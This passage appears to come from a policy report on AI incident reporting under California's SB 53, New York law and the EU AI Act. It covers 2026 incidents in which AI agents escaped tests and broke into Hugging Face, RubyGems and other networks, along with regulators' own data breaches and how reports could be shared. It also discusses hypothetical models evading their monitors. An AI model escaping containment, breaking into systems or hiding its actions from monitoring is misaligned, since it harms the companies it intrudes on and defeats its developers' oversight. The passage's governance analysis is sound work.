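The argument against is stronger. A model that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone, and the episode must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The answer could change if the agents had falsified records to hide the escape from OpenAI's staff. California's conclusion that the incident fell below the threshold is therefore reasonable on the published facts, and Fischer and Presta find that no break-in so far has clearly met the test.

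New York and Illinois could not have required a report, because their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Those laws use the same definition, so a 2027 repeat of the Hugging Face incident would probably not be reportable there either, and the shorter deadline would make no difference.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The near-miss rule is the more important change for the states, whose laws already cover internal use.

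### Whether the EU required a report

The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on the outcome, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. But Fischer and Presta, who cite the same article, think the definition arguably does not cover the Hugging Face incident, because the attack produced none of the four outcomes it lists.

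The disagreement depends on facts that are not public. If the models did costly damage to Hugging Face's servers, that could be serious harm to property. If they exposed European customers' personal data, that could infringe the EU's data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU, but that alone does not establish either kind of harm.

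Herbosch's warning about future incidents is convincing whatever the answer for Hugging Face. A model could escape in the same way in 2027 and enter a company's network, but read nothing and do no damage before the developer stops it. The developer's safeguards would have failed just as badly, but none of the four outcomes would have occurred. Whether the AI Office heard about the failure would depend on what the model happened to do after it escaped.

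Commission guidance fills part of this gap by treating cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it is not binding. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for an initial report. A company that follows the code would report many break-ins even if the act's definition did not clearly cover them.

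Even an incident with a serious outcome may fall outside the AI Act if it happened during testing. The act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test.

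A Commission official answered that the Office would not enforce the act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

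Others also reject a broad exemption. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

The Commission's comparison with a virus is a better argument that the act should apply than that it does. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines that as testing a system outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

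The Commission may have a simpler argument about the Hugging Face incident, one that does not require proving that an escape counts as a release. Faegre Drinker describes only one of the two OpenAI models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for work before release would not obviously cover it. But MLex describes the models as unreleased, so the argument depends on facts that the AI Office will need to establish.

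The RubyGems case is weaker. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules but acknowledges that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI says nothing harmful happened, while the researchers say the agents tried to exploit a flaw. Even so, an attempt that causes no damage produces none of the four outcomes. The date also complicates the case, because the reporting duty has applied since August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

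| Incident | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? | Known notice to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Arguable, if the harm was serious and the testing exemption does not apply | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Probably not | Unclear, for the same reasons | Anthropic briefed the Commission |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Probably not on the known facts | No formal report to the AI Office |
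| German website | Probably not | Doubtful, unless the site suffered serious harm | No report to the AI Office |
| Visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Anthropic told the US government |

The expected EU proceedings have a possible basis besides the reporting duty. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could therefore fine OpenAI for inadequate precautions even if it accepts that the company reported the Hugging Face incident properly.

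Article 93 of the act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine one that does not comply. Scannell therefore understated the AI Office's powers when telling MLex that fines are the most the office can impose.

### If California had designated a federal standard

Suppose that by 1 July 2026 a federal law had required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, Cal OES had designated that law, and OpenAI had chosen to follow it. If the law had copied the states' four triggers, the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen below the federal threshold as well as the state's.

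If the federal law also covered break-ins in which nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have owed the federal agency a report. California would still have had no right to a copy, because its deference clause does not require one. Cal OES would have learned of the incident only if the agency or OpenAI had chosen to tell it.

The designation would also have let Bonta seek a penalty if OpenAI had not reported the incident to the federal agency, because failing to meet the designated standard violates SB 53. That power would probably have mattered little for the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed within the month. It could have mattered for the RubyGems incident if the federal law covered attempted attacks.

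New York's rule would have worked better if it had been in force, because it requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. But the rule covers reports of a "critical safety incident", which the state defines narrowly. A developer could argue that it doesn't have to send New York a report on a break-in that only the federal law treats as an incident.

The federal documents published in October would probably not have helped. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA released voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, according to Hoefer. A state could designate them only if they also set an adequate standard for *reporting* incidents. Michael's planned process is a more promising candidate, but the government would have to publish it as a regulation or guidance.

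### If California and the AI Office had tried to share

Cal OES may have had nothing to send, since California did not consider the Hugging Face incident reportable. Even if Cal OES had held a report, the report could have reached Brussels only through a federal agency, because SB 53 does not list foreign governments as recipients.

The AI Office had a report from OpenAI, but it could not have sent the confidential contents to California without OpenAI's consent. Article 78(5) requires a confidentiality arrangement, and none is known to exist with California or any federal agency. Under such an arrangement, the Attorney General would have fit the term "regulatory authority" better than Cal OES, because he enforces SB 53.

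Since 16 November, however, the Attorney General has also been OpenAI's opponent in court. Unless the arrangement limited how California could use the report, OpenAI's own account could become evidence against the company. OpenAI could have signed a waiver in July to let the two authorities talk, but it has much less reason to do so now.

California can seek the document more directly by requesting it from OpenAI as a party to a lawsuit. Article 78 binds the authorities that hold a report, but it does not stop a court from ordering OpenAI to hand over its own copy. The state can ask for what OpenAI told the AI Office, except any privileged passages, though OpenAI would probably ask the judge to keep it out of the public record. The FTC can seek the same material through its demand for documents.

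Court disclosure can help prove what went wrong, but it may take months, which is too slow to stop an attack in progress. It also depends on a lawsuit, and California has not announced one against Anthropic over its three break-ins.

### What a shared file would have added

EU regulators would have learned very little from a California report on the Hugging Face incident, because the state's form is so short. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed a third-party investigation, and Anthropic published a comprehensive report on its own break-ins. All of these would contain far more detail than the form.

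California would have gained more from the European file. The AI Act requires developers to report "possible corrective measures" as well as the incident, according to the text quoted by act legal. The companies' replies to the Commission's later questions may be even more valuable, because they should give the number of incidents, including any they have not published. California could have compared those numbers with the internal-use summaries it receives and asked about any incident missing from them.

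An early copy might also have given the state some warning. The Commission heard about both incidents before they became public, although how long before is unknown. If the models had stolen passwords that still worked, even two days would have given California time to warn other companies that used them.

Sharing would have helped least in the RubyGems incident, because OpenAI filed no formal report and the AI Office therefore had none to pass on. The Commission's scientific advisers have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to the Euronews account in Bot Mutiny. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures.

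OpenAI also said it could not confirm what its agents had tried to do on RubyGems. GovAI recommends rules requiring developers to preserve specified data, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer. Without such records, reading the AI Office's correspondence with OpenAI would not have helped a California regulator tell whether the agents had attacked the registry or merely used it.

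## Whether sharing brings more scrutiny or more exposure

California, the European Commission and the FTC have each pursued OpenAI over the break-ins of 2026, but there is no public sign that they have compared what they hold. The case for letting them do so runs in four steps:

1. Authorities differ in expertise and legal powers, so one may be able to use a report that another can't.
2. Each authority sees only part of what a developer does.
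3. Officials who compare several filings will notice omissions and contradictions.
4. Sharing reports therefore improves oversight.

The first two premises are largely true, but the third is true of only some documents. The conclusion also assumes that the recipient has people who understand the report and a way to act on it, which is often doubtful.

### What a second reader can do

Few government offices have both the expertise to evaluate AI models and the power to act against their developers. CAISI tests models but has no power over developers, while the AI Office can both test models and impose fines. In early 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found that Cal OES had no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that California's Attorney General had no clear mandate to intervene unless a company had broken the law. No federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic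 AI risks. Both California offices still needed specialists who could evaluate incidents.

Sharing is therefore more useful when reports go from California to Brussels than the other way, but SB 53 makes no provision for sending them there. Suppose a developer reports that a model has been hiding its actions from monitoring software. If Cal OES could pass the report to the AI Office, the Office could demand the test records and, if they were alarming, ask the developer to restrict the model. If the AI Office instead passed such a report to Cal OES, California officials might understand the danger but be able to do little except warn people.

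The volume of reports is a smaller obstacle for a state than the expertise needed to assess them. By the Institute's count, the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. Even if five large developers filed every three months, a state would receive twenty internal-use summaries a year, which a small office can read. But judging whether a developer properly tested its model's ability to help with pathogens requires a biologist who knows how such tests go wrong. An office without one gains little from receiving more reports.

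State law also lets officials forward a report without requiring the recipient to investigate it, or even to reply. When two authorities hold the same report, each may assume that the other is handling it. The EU's amended rules address one version of this problem by giving the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will investigate. An American agency could do something similar without new legislation by stating in its covering letter who is leading the inquiry and what it wants the recipient to do.

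### What comparison can catch

Even within one state, no single office receives all the reports. In California, companies report incidents to Cal OES, while employees take warnings to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General in March that a model has been evading its monitors since January, and the developer's next internal-use summary to Cal OES describes those monitors as effective. Neither office would notice the contradiction alone, but Cal OES could compare the two accounts if the Attorney General forwarded the warning. The Institute recommends that the offices work closely together.

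The gaps between governments are wider. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a company missing from the Institute's January count, such as Anthropic, might have had to report incidents to the EU but not to California.

Comparing two reports from the same developer has limited value. The same lawyers probably drafted both, and a company that wants to hide a fact will leave it out of every filing. Many differences will have innocent explanations. For example, a developer may attribute an incident to a software fault in a report filed in New York after three days, then to the model in one filed in California twelve days later, because its engineers had learned more by then.

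Officials learn more when the reports come from different sources. Once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, victims' reports of cyberattacks could reveal an incident that the developer had told nobody about. Employees' warnings, auditors' findings and CAISI's test results could also do this, but exchanging the developer's own filings cannot.

Regulators could do some of this checking without sharing the file. If the law and a suitable arrangement allowed it, the New York office could ask the AI Office whether a named developer had reported an incident on 1 March. If it had, and New York had received nothing, the New York office could ask the developer why. The reason might be that the incident fell outside New York's narrower definition. The AI Office's answer may be confidential, but a thief would gain far less from a "yes" than from a description of how the model escaped.

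None of this informs the public, though sharing could make the states' yearly summaries more useful. Because the summaries are anonymous, a reader who adds up the three states' figures may count a single incident three times. If the agencies agreed on a common reference number for each incident, they could publish how many incidents were reported to more than one state without identifying anyone.

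### How deference changes the number of copies

When several governments want the same information, deference reduces the number of governments that hold it, while sharing increases that number.

If a federal law requires incident reports and the three states keep their own rules, four governments will hold a report on the same accident. If all three states designated the federal law and the developer chose to follow it everywhere, only the federal agency and the New York office would be certain to receive one. Sharing could then increase the number of holders again, by one with each transfer.

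California's clause eliminates a second reader of the reports but also a second place they could be stolen from, while New York's copy rule keeps both.

California's approach improves security only modestly, because a thief would learn so little from the state's short form. If the federal report is longer, deference could leave New York protecting a more valuable file than its own form would have produced.

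The documents that would help a second regulator most, such as internal-use summaries and detailed answers to follow-up questions, are the ones a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal. Forwarding only the short form adds little risk, but the second regulator would learn little from it.

### Regulators that lost control of confidential files

The fear of theft is realistic. In December 2020 the EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna all acknowledged that the intruders had accessed documents from their submissions. By January some of the material was on the internet, including documents that belonged to third parties, and the EMA was still notifying them.

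The leak also contained internal emails about the evaluation of the vaccines. According to the EMA, the hackers had altered some of them before publication "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". Someone could also alter a stolen AI incident report, for example by inserting a sentence to suggest that officials had ignored a warning. The agency might be able to disprove it only by publishing the confidential original.

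From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a device protecting the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, through which chemical plants told CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, what dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) warned that the intruder might have accessed their vulnerability assessments and site security plans, but it had found no evidence that data left the system. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

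Two details of that case are less reassuring. CISA was still storing secrets submitted as far back as 2007, although it could no longer enforce the rules under which it had collected them because Congress had let the programme lapse in July 2023. The letter is dated 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion.

The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, lasted much longer. Sagalow (2025), a journalist at S&P Global, reported that intruders had access to the agency's email from May 2023 to February 2025, when Microsoft noticed suspicious activity and alerted the agency. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) put the number of accounts at more than 100. The OCC (2025) explained in a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April that the intruders reached those accounts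 through one service account with administrator privileges.

Six days before that letter, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The emails may also have contained banks' assessments of weaknesses in their own cyber defences, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. An AI developer would hand over similar information if it described how a model got past its safeguards.

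JPMorgan Chase and BNY paused electronic sharing with the OCC after the breach. Bank of America reportedly did the same, though Banking Dive noted that not every bank did. The OCC had published a notice in February, but many banks learned of the breach only from press reports in April. Carleton Goss, a former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow, "I don't think it's crazy for the banks to take this position," since banks also owe confidentiality to other parties.

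### Breaches in 2026

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has had at least three intrusions this year. The first, reported in February, may have exposed some employees' personal data, according to SecurityWeek. In March, attackers used a compromised security tool to obtain a key to the Commission's web-hosting account and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which an extortion group then published. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions, found that the data related to websites of up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them EU bodies other than the Commission.

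The third attack involved AI. The Commission detected it on 22 October, and it disrupted several internal applications for about ten days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The attackers also took names and email addresses from a training website. On 23 November a spokesperson declined to confirm that the attack was under control, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). None of these accounts mentions filings under the AI Act.

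National governments inside the Union have also had security breaches. Paganini (2026) reported in *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying* that an unidentified attacker had taken 130 gigabytes of Bulgarian government files. The shared duty of secrecy under Article 78 does not make every member state's computers equally secure.

The closest US case is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives confidential reports of suspicious transactions from banks. On 24 November it announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its systems. Investigators had found no evidence that the intruder reached the database of banks' reports, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). The article also lists breaches or outages this year at the departments of Defense,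 Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, and reported breaches at the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies.

After the hack, FinCEN also took systems offline and told banks to call a hotline if they needed to get a report to law enforcement. Constantin (2026) reported in *FinCEN hack* that the agency gave filers until 30 December. A state that requires AI incident reports within 72 hours needs a similar fallback, because a breach can stop new reports from arriving as well as expose old ones.

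Foreign regulators are vulnerable to hacking too. In Canada, hackers got into the system that companies use to seek permission to trade in military goods and technology (Washenko, 2026, *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*). Canada's foreign minister said the breach affected about 125,000 documents (SecurityWeek, 2026, *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack*).

No breach of Cal OES or New York's Department of Financial Services seems to have become public in 2026. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the Bulgarian and OCC intrusions went unnoticed for so long.

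### A rough calculation

Sharing a report with more authorities could quickly raise the chance of a breach. If each authority holding the report has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others, the chance that five authorities all avoid a breach that year is 0.98^5, or 90.4%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single holder. In general, with *n* holders and a yearly chance *p* for each, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

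| Holders of the report | If *p* is 0.5% | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the first recipient | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 2: a federal agency and the New York office | 1.0% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| 5: the AI Office, a federal agency and three states | 2.5% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 32: those five and one authority in each EU member state | 14.8% | 47.6% | 80.6% |

The 2% figure is invented, and nobody has good data to replace it. The real figure may also be rising. The October attack on the Commission used Artex, a publicly available tool that automates much of the work of hacking, and CERT-EU expects the tool to make attacks more frequent and more successful.

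Authorities also differ in how well they protect their files, so choosing recipients carefully can matter more than limiting their number. If four authorities each have a 1% chance of a breach and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one breach is about 23%. Leaving out the fifth would cut it to about 4%.

Breaches are also not independent. Authorities buy the same software and often use the same hosting companies, and one breach through a single Commission account affected 71 clients. In the extreme case, all 32 holders share a single weakness that attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting. The chance of a leak is then 2% rather than 48%, although every copy would leak at once. The first leak of a secret does most of the damage, so the table overstates the risk when holders share weaknesses.

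The table also counts any breach of an authority as the loss of the report, but FinCEN's experience suggests that an intruder can get into an agency without reaching its most sensitive database. If only one breach in four reached the reports, the 2% would become 0.5%, and the figure for 32 holders would fall to about 15%.

A year is too short a period, however, if agencies keep reports for longer. One holder that keeps a report for five years faces the same 9.6% chance as five holders that keep it for one year. If five holders keep it for ten years, the chance is 64%. Article 78 requires authorities to delete data they no longer need. If they comply, this could reduce the risk as much as a limit on sharing would.

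Sending some authorities only a summary reduces the chance that the full report leaks. If two authorities hold the full report and the other 30 receive a one-page summary, that chance is 4%, although the chance that either document leaks is still 48%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the summary contains. A summary that leaves out the company's name and the method of attack would do limited harm if it leaked, but it might not help the recipient much either. A redacted report is a compromise between the full report and a summary, since the recipient can ask about a missing paragraph if it needs it.

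If officials read the report on the first holder's system without taking a copy, the number of holders returns to one. The risk stays slightly above the original 2%, because each outside reader needs an account, which an attacker can steal. A platform shared by several states also puts all their files in one place, so a breach would be less likely than with many separate copies but much worse.

### When another authority uses the report

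A developer may worry more that the recipient of a report will use it against the company than that someone will steal it. Suppose a company tells the New York office that its engineers had known about a fault in their monitoring software for three weeks before an accident. New York passes the report to California's Attorney General, who finds that during those weeks the company had published a statement calling the software reliable. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, so the Attorney General can use a report meant to help New York understand the accident as evidence for a fine.

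The public may want that, since the company broke the law and sharing exposed the violation. The objection is that in its next report, the company might leave out when its engineers learned of the fault, unless the form required that information.

CIRCIA contains a sensible compromise. It bars federal, state and local governments from regulating or penalising a company on the basis of information they obtained *solely* through its incident report to CISA. A government with other evidence, such as documents it demanded under its own powers, can still act. The bar also does not apply to any government that expressly lets companies meet its reporting requirements by reporting to CISA.

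The same exception would suit the state AI laws well. If California accepted a federal report in place of the one it requires, it could use the federal report in the same ways. If it only received a copy of a report owed to New York, it could use the copy to warn people and decide where to investigate, but would have to gather its own evidence before seeking a fine. Critics could fairly object that evidence is hard to gather once a company knows the state is investigating. A right to demand that the company preserve its records would address much of that concern.

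A limit on use can be difficult to enforce because an official who has read a report cannot forget it. In a later case, the company may suspect that investigators knew which documents to ask for only because of the report. The word "solely" in CIRCIA avoids most such arguments by allowing the government to follow these leads. A stricter rule would encourage more candour, but it could let a company protect itself from punishment by reporting its worst conduct first.

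Other conflicts arise because the recipient has legal duties that the sender does not. Suppose an American agency promises the AI Office secrecy in return for a report on the theft of a model's weights. The agency then shares the report with federal prosecutors, who charge a suspect, but the report contains signs that someone else was responsible. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, despite the agency's promise. A judge could restrict who sees the report, but the AI Office would have lost control of it. Public-records laws and demands from legislators can cause similar conflicts.

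### Whether developers would write less

The banks' reaction to the OCC breach is useful but limited evidence about candour. Sagalow and Bloomberg Law mainly describe banks changing how they sent information because of security concerns. Advisers suggested using paper, flash drives or encrypted platforms instead of email. This doesn't show that the banks told examiners less about their finances. Banks also deal with resident examiners who can ask for more information, whereas Cal OES receives a form.

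Fear of punishment is more likely to change what a company writes. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by separating safety reports from enforcement. Pilots and air traffic controllers send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year. The comparison supports limits on how governments use AI safety reports, but it is imperfect because the aviation reports are voluntary and come from individuals who fear for their licences. AI companies must report, and their reports concern events closer to the accidents and crimes that the aviation rule leaves unprotected.

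A wary AI developer would probably still file a report, but it would write only that "a monitoring control did not perform as intended." That sentence may be true, and it may even satisfy a form that asks only for a plain statement of what happened. But the report would leave out useful details that the form doesn't require, such as the engineers' theory of the cause, the earlier warnings they missed and the other models that might have the same fault.

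Sharing could also make reports more accurate. A company takes a bigger risk by giving regulators in New York and Brussels inconsistent accounts if it expects them to compare reports. One legal team will therefore check every filing against the others, which will probably lead to fewer false statements but also fewer revealing ones. That tradeoff is good for the short incident form, which has little detail to lose, but bad for internal-use summaries, which are useful to a regulator almost entirely because of details the company could have left out.

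### Technical safeguards

Access rules help mainly against careless or curious officials. If only four named people at the receiving agency may open a report, fewer people could leak it or mention it to a prosecutor. But the OCC breach shows how an attacker can get around such rules, because an administrator's account can open hundreds of examiners' mailboxes. An agency that restricts who may read a report therefore also has to restrict who can manage the system that stores it, including contractors. After its breach, the OCC tightened its oversight of the contractors who ran its email.

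Audit logs record who opened a file and when. They do not prevent theft, and they can help stop it sooner only if someone checks them. They are more dependable for establishing afterwards what an intruder accessed. Within about two months of discovering the breach, the OCC had identified which mailboxes and messages the intruder had accessed and when, though it was still working out what the messages contained. Logs can also help settle disputes about limits on use by showing whether an investigator opened the developer's report before demanding a particular document.

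Encryption has the best record in these cases. The chemical plants' security plans were at least as dangerous as most AI incident reports would be, and an intruder who had reached the edge of the system apparently got none of them. Email is a bad way to send such files and a worse way to store them. Lisa Sotto, a lawyer who advises companies on cybersecurity, told Sagalow that the OCC should have moved sensitive material to a more secure archive, though she conceded that this is extremely difficult for an agency that does so much of its work by email.

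An authority that lacks expertise could also bring in an expert to read a report instead of sending it out. Gauci proposes that the EU's scientific panel on AI assess algorithms for national authorities under a strict duty of secrecy. A state could similarly have a federal scientist read the report in the state's office and leave without a copy. Many recipients cannot judge what they read, which is the main weakness in the case for sharing. This arrangement addresses that weakness without storing the report in another place. It works less well in an emergency, when officials in several places need the same facts within hours.

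Any arrangement should also set a deadline for disclosing a breach. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an accident. An agency that receives their secrets could reasonably have the same time to tell the sender and the developer that an intruder may have read those secrets. CISA's letter to the chemical companies would have missed that deadline by more than four months. An early warning would let a developer change its safeguards before anyone could use the stolen description to get past them.
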